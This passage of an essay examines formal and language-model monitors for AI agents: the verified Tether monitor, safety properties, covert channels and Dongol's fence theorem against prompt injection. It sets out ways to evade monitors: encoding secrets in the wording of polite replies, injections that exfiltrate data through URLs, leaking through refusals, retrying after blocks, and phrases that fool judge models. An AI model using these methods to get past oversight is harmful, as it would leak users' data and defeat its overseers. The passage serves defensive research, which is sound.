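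The proofs work by induction, like the theorem behind the military rules. For the rule on secrets, suppose that *T* is no higher than Sensitive. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can change *T*, and the policy allows these actions only if the source's label is also no higher than Sensitive. *T* then becomes the higher of its old value and the source's label, so it remains no higher than Sensitive. Every allowed step therefore preserves the invariant, so it holds however many steps the agent takes. A language model wrote the proofs, which is safe because Lean's kernel checked them.

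The team also proved some properties of the policy language. For example, adding a more permissive rule can never override an existing refusal, and changing the order of the rules never changes a decision. These properties help people maintain a long policy.

The invariants still need careful reading. In the published policy, the list of approved machines starts as a wildcard that matches every machine on the internet. Until somebody replaces it, the last invariant in the table is true but forbids nothing. Unlabelled files count as Public, so every theorem will still hold if the office manager forgets to label the salary file and Tether lets the assistant upload it.

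The larger gap is that the proofs concern abstract actions, and nobody has proved that Isolate translates system calls into the right abstract actions. If Isolate missed a way of copying the inventory into the report, the report's label would stay Public and the policy engine would allow the upload.

The researchers tested this link in two ways. They generated random chains of file operations, worked out the correct decision for each, and carried them out by different means, such as ordinary copy commands, pipelines of several programs or direct transfers inside the operating system. Any difference between the correct decision and the actual one revealed an error in Isolate. They also told another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to get past Tether by stealing a secret file or altering a protected one. The model's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero across three versions of the system. One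 of the gaps in the system involved hard links, which give a single file more than one name.

Sistla and colleagues point out that each successful attack on such a monitor has a definite cause that engineers can fix permanently, which is an advantage over adjusting a language model's prompt. But the attack success rate of zero comes from testing, which the 1972 panel considered inadequate evidence, and a more capable attacker might find gaps that Gemini 3.8 Flash missed. The test also discarded any action outside the range that Tether can model.

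Tether's trusted computing base is much bigger than its policy engine. The researchers list the host's operating-system kernel, the software that traces system calls, the temporary file layer, the network proxy, Isolate, and Lean's compiler and runtime as parts of it. A verified policy of 24 rules thus depends on the whole Linux kernel. The prototype runs the policy directly in Lean, so an error in the Lean runtime like the one kirancodes.me describes could affect Tether too.

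Cedar's developers accept a similar gap for the sake of speed. They wrote a formal version of the language in Lean, but real products use a separate program to make decisions. The developers give both versions the same inputs and compare the answers, a method called differential testing. Cedar also has a verified tool for analysing policies, but it covers only single requests, not sequences of requests.

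Engineers can therefore meet the panel's third requirement for the component that makes the decision, but not yet for everything the decision depends on. Proofs about compiled programs and hardware could eventually cover part of the rest. For Isolate, someone would first have to specify how every Linux system call affects the flow of data.

### How Tether performed

Tether was tested on two collections of recorded agent sessions, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some sessions the agent did only honest work, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in the main test and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 honest sessions (4.7 percent).

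Under the Wilson method, 344 successes out of 344 are compatible with a true rate as low as 98.9 percent. But the researchers included only sessions in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a type that Tether can trace and model. The result shows that the policy and the translation work well together on such actions, but it does not show that Tether stops nearly every attack. The agents were also not trying to evade Tether, since the researchers replayed their recorded commands afterwards.

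The false-alarm rate may also be too favourable. Sistla and colleagues recall that practical rules for SELinux took about five years to develop. To write theirs faster, they had a language model propose a policy, ran it on sessions from the benchmarks, and revised the rules until the policy kept its invariants without blocking too much honest work. They set each task's labels and exceptions from the description of the honest task alone, so the policy contained no hints about the attacks. But they still tuned it on some of the benchmark material, so it will probably raise more false alarms on new work.

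Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from agents editing protected files that the task had not mentioned, and 7 from agents contacting unlisted machines. A cautious administrator might want to know about both kinds. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opens secret files along with the rest, so Tether must treat the agent as having read them.

Even a low false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains an attack. If Tether caught every attack, then out of 100,000 sessions it would block 100 attacks and about 4,700 honest sessions. About 98 percent of the blocked sessions would be honest, and people who see that many false alarms tend to start approving everything.

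The researchers also looked at trajectories (recorded sequences of actions) outside the main test. They judged that no formal monitor could catch 28.2 percent of trajectories in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 percent in LinuxArena, because the harm depended on the meaning of the content. For example, an agent might put malicious code into a file it has permission to edit. The paper does not make clear whether these are percentages of all the trajectories the researchers could replay or only of those outside the main test.

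A further 36.3 percent and 71.5 percent, respectively, involved databases or programs running in the background. Tether does not model what happens inside these, but it can detect when an agent uses them and either block the action or ask the user. If the agent's job is to maintain a database, blocking would also stop its legitimate work.

### A language model as the monitor

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model, the reviewer, checks each action against rules written in ordinary language before it runs. Sistla and colleagues ran a public implementation of auto mode on the same sessions as Tether, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer. They tested it once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy and labels added to its instructions.

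| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | False alarms | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Auto mode with its default rules blocked 91.6 percent of the attacks and raised false alarms in 9.7 percent of honest sessions, mostly by refusing file edits that the task had explicitly allowed. With Tether's policy, it raised false alarms in only 3.5 percent of honest sessions but blocked fewer attacks, 89.2 percent. Even with the list of approved machines, it let through some requests to other machines. Neither version caught attacks hidden inside scripts, whose effects do not appear in the command that starts them.

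The comparison favours Tether because it includes only sessions that Tether could model. Even so, on LinuxArena the reviewer with the policy raised about a third as many false alarms as Tether and missed only two attacks.

A language model is a very poor monitor by the 1972 requirements. It has billions of parameters, and nobody can state formally what it should do, let alone prove that it does it. In these tests, its verdict on the same session could change from one run to the next. A hostile agent can also persuade the monitor, and an injected instruction that hijacks the agent may work on the monitor too.

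But a language model can assess what an action is for. For example, it can identify that a change to a permitted file adds a way for outsiders to log in, which no rule about labels would detect. Roughly a quarter of the trajectories that Sistla and colleagues examined needed this kind of judgement.

The methods can be combined in two ways, which affect the trusted computing base differently. Sistla and colleagues suggest letting a language model translate actions with a hidden meaning into abstract ones, which the proved rules would check. The guarantees for those actions would depend on the model's translation, so the model would become part of the trusted computing base.

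The alternative is to require approval from both the rules and the reviewer. A deceived reviewer can then only fail to object, and the agent still cannot do anything the rules forbid. Even a hostile reviewer therefore stays outside the trusted computing base for the proved invariants. Requiring both approvals does cause more false alarms. On these benchmarks, Tether combined with the reviewer that had its policy would have stopped between 6.4 and 8.1 percent of honest sessions, depending on how many of their false alarms fell on the same sessions.

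## Which rules can a monitor enforce by watching a single run?

A monitor may apply its rules without error and still be unable to enforce the rule that people want, because it observes only one run of the agent, as it happens. It has no information about what the agent will do next, or what it would have done if given different documents. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out what these limits imply.

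A run is the sequence of actions a program takes, such as reading the mailbox, opening a file and sending a message. Schneider considered monitors that check each action before it happens and either allow it or stop the program. Most reference monitors, security kernels and firewalls work this way. Such a monitor can enforce a rule exactly only if every violation can be detected after a finite number of actions, when nothing the program does later could make the run comply. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties, and often paraphrase them as "nothing bad ever happens".

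"The assistant sends no mail to strangers" is a safety property because once the assistant has sent such a message, nothing it does later can undo the violation. The rule "the assistant eventually answers every supplier" is not a safety property. However long a supplier's letter has waited, the assistant could still answer it, so the monitor can never determine that the assistant has broken the rule.

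### The definition

Let *G* be the set of runs that a rule permits. Write σ for a run, σ[..*i*] for its first *i* actions, and σ[..*i*]τ for those actions followed by some continuation τ. The rule is a safety property if

for every σ ∉ *G* there is an *i* such that, for every τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *G*.

Schneider argues that a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes only the current run, so the rule must pass or fail each run on its own. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor has to step in as soon as the run so far breaks the rule, even if a later action would have repaired it. The monitor must also reject a bad run after finitely many actions. Any rule that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

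The theorem is about enforcing a rule exactly. A monitor can always enforce a stricter rule instead, and the strictest one refuses everything.

Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit.

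### No mail after the salary file

Schneider expressed enforceable rules as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, and each state has a list of the actions it accepts and the state each action leads to. The monitor tracks the current state and stops the run if the next action is not on that state's list.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. For the office assistant, the rule might be "no mail after reading the salary file". The automaton for this rule needs two states, "unread" and "read", and starts in "unread". Reading the salary file moves it to "read", and any other action, including sending mail, leaves it in "unread". Once in "read", it stays there and accepts every action except sending mail.

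The table follows the automaton through two runs.

| Step | Run A | State afterwards | Run B | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the mailbox | unread | Read the mailbox | unread |
| 2 | Mail the supplier about Thursday | unread | Read the salary file | read |
| 3 | Read the salary file | read | Mail the supplier about Thursday | none; the monitor stops the run |

The two runs contain the same three requests, and the office's access matrix permits all of them, so a monitor without memory would allow both runs. The automaton distinguishes them with a single bit of memory. But its rule is stricter than the office needs, because the office wants only to keep the salaries from leaving, and the note about Thursday is harmless in run B too. Sistla and colleagues accept similar strictness in Tether. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the contents as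 possibly having passed between them.

Other rules need more memory. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a typical rule for agents: any irreversible action on an object requires an earlier approval for that object. The monitor has to remember every approval to enforce this rule, and it needs a counter to enforce a limit on a total.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a limit of this kind on how much of a calendar an agent could disclose. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was permissible on its own. With a guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented all such failures and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs.

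More expressive rules are harder to check in advance. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever refuse anything if the rule language has two counters that can rise and fall and be tested for zero. A program can determine this for a more limited language, in which counters only rise and each is compared with a fixed limit. The limited language still covers spending caps and rules such as "send nothing after the user withdraws access".

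### Getting the work done

Schneider also considered a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing, so a monitor that only allows or stops actions cannot guarantee that the customer gets the service.

The same is true of most of what people want from an AI agent. An assistant that never acts obeys the rules against mailing strangers and leaking salaries. A hostile model could sabotage the office without breaking any of these rules by leaving important letters unanswered. The manager could set a deadline, such as no more than 20 other actions before answering a letter, which would be a safety property. But at the deadline the monitor can only stop the assistant, which leaves the letter unanswered.

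### Rules that compare runs

Some rules cannot be checked against one run alone, because they concern how a system's possible runs relate to each other. These rules are called hyperproperties, and Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a general theory of them in *Hyperproperties*. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, dates the name to their 2008 work but notes that many branches of computer science had studied such rules long before.

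Let *T* be the set of all runs a system can produce. An ordinary rule is a set *P* of permitted runs, and the system obeys it if *T* ⊆ *P*. A hyperproperty is a set **H** of permitted *sets* of runs, and the system obeys it if *T* ∈ **H**.

Suppose an office wants replies within a minute on average. If each run must meet that average, a run can be judged by itself. If the average is taken across all possible runs, a slow run may be acceptable because others are fast, so the rule is a hyperproperty, meaning a property of the whole set of runs. A better-known example is noninterference, which requires that secrets have no effect on what outsiders can observe.

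Stopping a run early never breaks a safety property, but removing some of a program's possible runs can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies the rule that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Removing every run except those that output the secret bit breaks the rule, even though each remaining run was allowed before.

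Pandey and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that schedules meetings. It is allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the free slots are the same but the busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is fine on its own, but together they show that the offer depended on something the assistant was supposed to keep private.

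This rule requires two runs with the same task and the same free slots to lead to the same offer. Any single run satisfies it, because a violation takes two runs with different offers. So a monitor that observes one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't flag any run, however intelligent the monitor is, and it misses every violation.

Pandey and colleagues also tested nine language models as monitors on the example, with 30 trials each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked an action in three trials, about as rarely as in a harmless control. When they saw both runs, eight detected the problem every time and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17 trials. The failure on single runs is unsurprising, since the models lacked the information they needed. Llama-4-Maverick's result is more useful because it shows that a model can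 miss the problem even when it sees both runs.

The example shows only that such a leak is possible, and the researchers found none in 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer who wants to rule it out can rerun the assistant with different reasons in the calendar and compare the offers. This takes many runs, because language models often vary their answers at random and a difference between two runs may be due to chance. A simpler remedy is to give the part of the system that writes the offer only the list of free slots.

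### Withholding an action and releasing it later

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than allow an action or stop the program. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can also suppress individual actions and insert actions of their own. A monitor with both powers, called an edit automaton, can withhold an action and release it later.

Suppose the office requires the assistant to follow every order to a supplier with a copy to the bookkeeper. This is not a safety property, because a run that contains an order without a copy breaks the rule if it ends there, but the next action can still put it right. The assistant makes two requests:

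1. mail the order to the supplier;
2. mail the copy to the bookkeeper.

A monitor that can only allow a request or stop the assistant has to decide at the first request. If it allows the order, the copy may never follow, but if it stops the assistant, it may interrupt a run that would have obeyed the rule. An edit automaton withholds the order until the assistant requests to send the copy, then releases both messages. If the second request never comes, neither message leaves the office, and the rule still holds.

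Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for every rule that a program can check on a single finite run. The monitor withholds all actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them. It still cannot enforce hyperproperties, and the method doesn't ensure that the supplier gets the order. The monitor could send the bookkeeper's copy itself, but it could not insert an action that needs a password it lacks, or a letter that only the model can write.

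Delay can also change what a program does. Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor able to suppress and insert actions can still enforce only safety properties if every permitted action has to take effect before the program moves on and the monitor can assume nothing about the program in advance. This is often the situation with programs that need an answer before they can continue, and agents are largely programs of this sort. The assistant can carry on while an order waits, if the harness gives it a provisional confirmation, but it cannot summarise a file that the monitor has not yet let it read. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a working monitor that withholds some actions but must decide immediately on any request whose real answer the agent needs.

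### What this means for a language model

None of these proofs depends on how the program chooses its actions. The two-state automaton blocks mail after the program has read the salary file, whether that program is a ten-line script, a hijacked model, a hostile model far more intelligent than its users, or a future model that nobody has tested. This is the strongest part of the precedent, because most other evidence about a model comes from its past behavior.

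The guarantee covers only the actions that reach the monitor. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and that the rule's definition of "send" must include them all. A definition that covered only the mail tool would miss messages sent by the assistant's mail script.

A monitor can enforce only rules written in terms it can evaluate. Ray contrasts a cap on payments, which a program can check exactly, with a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved people. The ban also looks like a safety property, but something has to decide whether a message contains personal information. That is usually a language model, which can make mistakes, so the monitor is only as reliable as the model's answers.

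To test how easily such judgements change, Ray added a short phrase about an administrator's prior approval to 35 descriptions of harmful requests. For 8 of the 11 models acting as judges, the share of harmful requests missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The test used written instructions, not real tool calls, and a single fixed threshold for each judge, so it shows a weakness but doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed in practice.

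Somebody also has to decide where a run begins and ends. If the automaton returns to "unread" at the start of each session, an assistant that keeps notes between sessions can read the salaries in one session and mail them in the next. To prevent this, the monitor has to keep its state for as long as the assistant keeps its notes.

### An agent that can try again

Schneider's monitors stop a program that is about to break a rule. Agent monitors usually block the action, report this to the model and let it continue. Schneider noted that a few safety properties cannot be enforced if the program is allowed to continue. For example, if a program must do something within ten steps and has not done it by the tenth, stopping the program prevents a violation, but letting it take an eleventh step breaks the rule.

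For most rules, an exact check works just as well when the agent continues after a refusal. Ray proved that a monitor can enforce safety properties by refusing single actions, provided it can recognise which beginnings of a run are permissible. The proof covers agents that choose each request based on what has happened so far. For example, checking the contact list gives the same result however many times the assistant asks to mail a stranger.

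A fallible check is different because the agent can try again after each refusal. If a reviewer model misses 5 percent of forbidden requests, and its errors are independent, an agent that makes 20 attempts has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. An agent that learns from the refusals may do better. Even an honest agent may try another way, as Gemini CLI did when it switched to the shell.

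Refusals make a monitor harder to evaluate. Ray describes two agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them. After a refusal, one gives up and the other makes a new harmful request. Recordings of unmonitored sessions cannot distinguish the two, so they cannot show how well a monitor would work on either. Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded commands in their main test of Tether, so they could not observe how the agents would have responded to being blocked.

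Ray ran a small agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-like tasks with injected instructions, first without a monitor and then with each of two language models deciding which tool calls to block.

| | No monitor | Lenient monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | none | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks in 949 runs | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

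In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lenient monitor, and 22 others succeeded only with it. For the strict monitor, the figures were 34 and 5. Ray concludes that blocking an action can lead an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. If the agent's choices also vary by chance from run to run, the monitor may not have caused some of these differences.

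An operator could return to Schneider's arrangement and end the session at the first refusal. This would stop a hijacked or hostile model from trying again in that session, although a hostile model could try again in the next one. It would also make false alarms more disruptive, because each one would end a session with the work unfinished.

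## Can a monitor stop secrets leaving in messages it allows?

An assistant that is allowed to send mail can put a secret in it. The monitor can block mail to strangers, but it has to allow ordinary letters to suppliers for the assistant to be useful to the office. Lampson (1973) described this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, a year after the Air Force panel's report described the reference monitor.

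### The customer and the service

Lampson imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, meaning a program that somebody else owns. Access controls can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but it might still do its job badly or pass the customer's data to the program's owner. If it does its job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence and can demand compensation, whereas a leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and sorted the routes by which data can leak into three kinds.

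A storage channel is anything that the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Some are easy to overlook. For example, if the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, the service can signal to an outsider just by holding a file open for reading.

A legitimate channel is an output that the service is meant to produce. Lampson's example is the bill. The service's owner has to receive a copy, and the service could encode the customer's data in the amounts. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more.

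A covert channel is something that nobody intended for communication, such as a program's effect on the machine's speed, which other programs can observe. Later works, including the Orange Book, also use the term for storage channels.

Lampson's remedy for legitimate and covert channels was masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into them. To mask the bill, the customer works it out from published prices, and the service can only accept it or turn the job down. To mask the service's effect on the machine's speed, the operating system might have to slow the service down or create pointless disk traffic. Lampson expected this to be expensive. A customer who could accept some leakage might prefer to limit each channel's capacity, the amount of information it can carry.

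### Bits per second

The Orange Book took the easier course. At class B2, vendors had to search for storage channels and measure or estimate the highest rate at which each could leak. B3 extended the search to covert channels in general, and A1 required formal methods in the analysis. The book's *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gave three rates for judging the results. The last column of the table shows how long a channel running at each rate would take to leak a 256-bit cryptographic key, a common length.

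| Rate | Guidance | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Anything faster is "high" | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 4 minutes |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to record the use of anything faster | 43 minutes |

The highest figure was roughly the speed of many computer terminals, and according to the guideline, a system that could leak that fast should not be called secure. The guideline allowed slow channels because closing them would often slow the computer down for everybody.

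These limits make sense against someone stealing documents, because a page of 2,000 characters takes more than four hours to leak at one bit per second. They make less sense for a key, which is short and may unlock all the documents at once.

Engineers can't find covert channels just by looking for faults. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a paper from SRI, points out that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

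### How much a polite reply can carry

The letters that a language model writes are a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, and a roomy one. When a supplier asks whether a delivery can come on Thursday, the assistant can say yes in a great many ways. If the model can choose among *N* equally acceptable wordings, its choice can carry

log₂ *N* bits.

A short reply with ten places where either of two phrases would do has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible wordings, so the choice of wording can carry 10 bits. That is enough to encode one person's salary to the nearest thousand, up to about a million. Twenty-six such replies can carry a 256-bit key.

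All 26 replies could be true, polite and addressed to a contact, and none would contain the key, so a monitor could read every word and find nothing to object to. If the assistant spread the replies over a month, the key would leak at an average of about 0.0001 bits per second, a thousandth of the lowest rate in the Orange Book's guideline.

A letter with 1,024 acceptable wordings can convey at most 10 bits, and it conveys less if the model makes mistakes. The reader also has to know what each wording stands for. But longer letters have far more acceptable wordings, and a busy assistant may send hundreds of letters.

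### Noninterference

A stricter standard would require that secrets have no influence on what outsiders receive. Goguen and Meseguer formalized this idea in 1982 as noninterference. Rushby (1992) explains in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can affect what the second later sees.

Let α be any sequence of actions on a system that starts in state *s*₀, and let run(*s*₀, α) be the state it ends in. Write purge(α, *v*) for the same sequence after deleting every action by a party that must not influence *v*. The system is secure if, for every α and every action *a* that *v* can take,

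output(run(*s*₀, α), *a*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(α, *v*)), *a*).

Suppose the manager raises somebody's salary and a supplier then asks about Thursday. Noninterference requires the supplier's answer to be the same, word for word, as it would be if the raise were deleted from the history. It therefore rules out leaks through wording and any other channel in the mathematical description of the system. Because it compares possible runs, it is a hyperproperty, and a monitor that observes a single run cannot check it.

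Noninterference also rules out most useful assistants. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times. The calendar is private and the answer depends on it, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it does what its user wants. The office assistant does too if it has to look at the manager's calendar before agreeing to Thursday.

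Rushby's report considers policies that let secret information reach a lower level, but only through a designated component, the downgrader. One can prove that a system has no other route, but Rushby treats specifying what the downgrader must do as a separate problem. In the office, the language model writes the replies, so it would be the downgrader. The alternative is to write a release policy for every task, listing what the assistant may disclose, but people who want an assistant to save them work are unlikely to do that.

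### A comparison with an agent that never obeys

Dongol's proposal avoids the release policy by narrowing the question to what an attacker can learn through an injection that they could not have learned anyway. To answer it, the proposal compares the real agent with an imaginary one, called the reference agent.

The comparison needs an agent that works from a plan. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed list of steps before the agent reads any untrusted content. The language model then does the steps that need it, such as summarising an email. Every tool call and every read of untrusted content goes through a monitor. The reference agent has the same plan and monitor, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted content.

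Two runs of an agent leak a pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if the first run has secret σ₁ and the second σ₂, the attacker supplies the same content to both, and the attacker observes something different. Call the real agent *O* and the reference agent *V*. The real agent is relatively secure if

every pair of secrets that *O* leaks is a pair that *V* also leaks,

where the matching runs of *V* start with the same memory and trusted inputs as those of *O*.

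In Dongol's "leaky summariser" example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this plan never uses. The email, written by an attacker, tells the agent to fetch a page on the attacker's server and put the account number in the address. If the model obeys, the server receives the number, so the attacker can tell one account number from another. The reference agent never fetches anything, whatever the email contains, so the injection has added a leak and Alice's agent is not relatively secure.

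The fenced summariser differs only in its monitor, which withdraws the fetching tool when the agent reads the email. Dongol calls this withdrawal a fence. The model can still output a request for the page, but the monitor blocks it and the attacker sees nothing.

The calendar assistant also passes. An attacker can inject the instruction "send your calendar", but could have got the calendar by sending a genuine meeting request. The assistant fails if the injection also obtains a password reset code, which no meeting request would produce.

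The standard can be too weak. Suppose the plan has the agent tell an outsider whether a guess at a secret is right, which reveals only one bit per exchange, but an injection makes the agent send the whole secret. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two possible secrets, some guess would have distinguished them. Dongol therefore defines a uniform version, in which the reference agent's input cannot vary with the secrets. The agent in this example fails it, while the fence meets it.

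### The fence theorem

Dongol proves that a fence makes an agent relatively secure whatever its plan, under these conditions:

- the monitor withdraws a set of tools at the first untrusted read, and injected instructions can call only tools in that set;
- no trusted input ever gives one of those tools back;
- each injected instruction produces a single tool call;
- the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing does not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers;
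- the run comes to an end, or, if it can go on for ever, the model does not keep obeying injections for ever;
- the attacker sees the content and order of the messages it receives, but not their timing.

Under the last condition, the proof compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between consecutive reads, so it does not rule out a leak through the number of messages.

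In the proof, whenever the model makes an injected call, the monitor refuses it without any visible effect, and the reference agent waits. At every other step, the two agents do the same thing under the same monitor. The attacker therefore sees the same messages from both. The argument holds for any injected text and for calls that use any of the agent's secrets. Claude Code helped write the proofs, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked them.

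A real system must also satisfy seven assumptions. Trusted software must run the plan, so that the model cannot skip steps. Every route from the model to a tool or an outside source must pass through the monitor. The monitor must handle requests one at a time, and untrusted content must not enter the model's context until the monitor has allowed the read. Refusals must have no effect that the attacker can see. The attacker must not see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. Starting a new session must clear everything the model retains from untrusted content. Attackers must be unable to write to the sources that the plan treats as trusted, an assumption that fails if one of those sources is a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders.

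Such assumptions have failed in real products. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), a follow-up, models EchoLeak, an attack in which an email contained instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot to put the user's data into the address of an image in its answer. The user's software then sent the data to the attacker by fetching the image. Copilot often put images in its answers, so including one was normal and only the address was wrong. The follow-up also extends the fence theorem from leaks to unwanted actions.

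### Where the fence has to go

The comparison with a reference comes from research on processors, which sometimes execute instructions speculatively, before they know whether the program needs them. A barrier, or fence, just before the instruction that would leak a secret can prevent the leak. An agent's fence has to come earlier, because an injection supplies its own leaking call, which the model may make at any point after reading the injection. Dongol compares three plans involving an email, a secret and a tool for sending messages.

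| Order of steps | What an injected message could contain |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read the secret, withdraw the tool | The secret |
| Read the email, withdraw the tool, read the secret | Private data already in memory, for example from an earlier session |
| Withdraw the tool, read the email, read the secret | Nothing, because the monitor refuses it |

Under the second plan, the agent can no longer send anything by the time it has the secret, but between the first two steps it can still send whatever it remembers.

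The fence doesn't hinder the summariser, because its plan never fetches a page. It would greatly hinder the office assistant, which must read a supplier's letter before answering it, because the fence withdraws the mail tool once the letter has been read. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and is equally restricted, so a monitor that refuses everything trivially passes the test.

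Giving the tool back is risky while the model's context still contains the letter. Dongol shows that returning it is safe at the start of a fresh session. Alternatively, the user can approve each message. If Alice approves only the use of the mail tool, an injected message can go out first and use up her approval. If she approves an exact text, nothing else can go out, although an attacker who can time the message may learn whether that text matches some of her private data.

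The theorem is general about plans, but it does not apply to agents whose model chooses each tool call as it goes, because they have no plan to give to a reference agent. The office assistant and most coding agents work this way. The theorem also does not cover tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

The theorem doesn't cover the 26 polite replies either. It assumes that an injection can add a tool call but cannot change the wording of a reply that the plan itself sends. Dongol treats corrupted text separately, in agents where one model plans and another, without tools, answers questions about untrusted content. If the second model has access to the user's notes, an injection can make it quote them in an answer that the plan then sends. A monitor that labels private data can prevent this, but in Dongol's example it also blocks the honest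 reply. If the plan sends an outsider a 0 or a 1 depending on the answer, one bit still gets past the labels.

### What a refusal gives away

Refusing a request can reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, April 2026) describes an injection that tells an agent to read a protected system file. The monitor refuses with the message "permission denied". This reveals that the file exists, since a missing file would have produced "file not found". The agent then sends an email saying that the file exists, without including anything from the file.

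Systems that track secrets by labelling data miss what an agent learns from a refusal, because they label what a tool returns and a refused call returns no data. One refusal reveals little, but an agent can try many files. If each of *n* requests either succeeds or fails, the pattern of successes and failures can reveal up to *n* bits about what the system contains and how it is protected.

Chinaei's monitor records each refusal and links it to the agent's next tool call, which the policy can then block if it would send something outside. In three chosen test scenarios, one of them an attack of this kind, the monitor blocked attacks that a simpler tracking system let through. These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would catch a leak. Nobody outside the model can tell which later actions a refusal influenced, so the monitor relies on the order of events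 and will sometimes link a refusal to a call it didn't influence. It also links the refusal only to the next call, although the refusal stays in the model's context for much longer.

Dongol's fence theorem does not cover this attack, because it excludes models that time their actions according to the monitor's answers. In another of Dongol's examples, an agent's permission to use an internal tool depends on a private setting. An attacker who can see refusals learns the setting, even though the agent never sends it to anyone.

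How much this matters depends on what the rules reveal. When the office monitor refuses a stranger's address, the assistant learns only that the address is not a contact. A filter that blocked any message containing an employee's real salary would be much worse, since each refusal would confirm a guess. The monitor can hide the reason for a refusal by giving the same answer to every refused request, whether or not the file exists, but the assistant can still tell that the request was refused.

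### Limiting the capacity of outgoing mail

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, May 2026) revived the Orange Book's approach for agents. Metere, who works for the vendor Enclawed, wanted a monitor that reduces the capacity of outgoing messages to carry hidden data, without having to recognise that data. Relying on recognition is a poor defence because some ways of hiding data in text are provably undetectable.

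The monitor rewrites each message into a more standard form, which leaves the sender fewer choices that could encode a secret. It also gives each destination an allowance of bits that refills at a set rate. Each message uses up some of the allowance, based on an estimate of how much it could be hiding. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

To measure what still gets through, Metere had test programs hide random bits in messages and other programs try to recover them after the monitor had done its work. If *X* is a hidden bit and *Y* the recovered one, the remaining capacity is their mutual information:

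I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ p(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) p(*y*)) ].

This is 1 if the receiver always recovers the bit and 0 if the receiver can do no better than guess at random. A receiver who is right three times in four, whichever bit was hidden, gets about 0.19 bits.

Metere tried 15 ways of hiding data in text, images, sound and the timing of messages. With every defence switched on, 14 of them carried no data, and the other, which used the overall brightness of images, carried up to three bits per image. Under the default settings, chosen to leave honest messages intact, the monitor removed only about 60 percent of the capacity for hidden data in the text tests. Data hidden in word choice got through intact, though the monitor flagged it every time.

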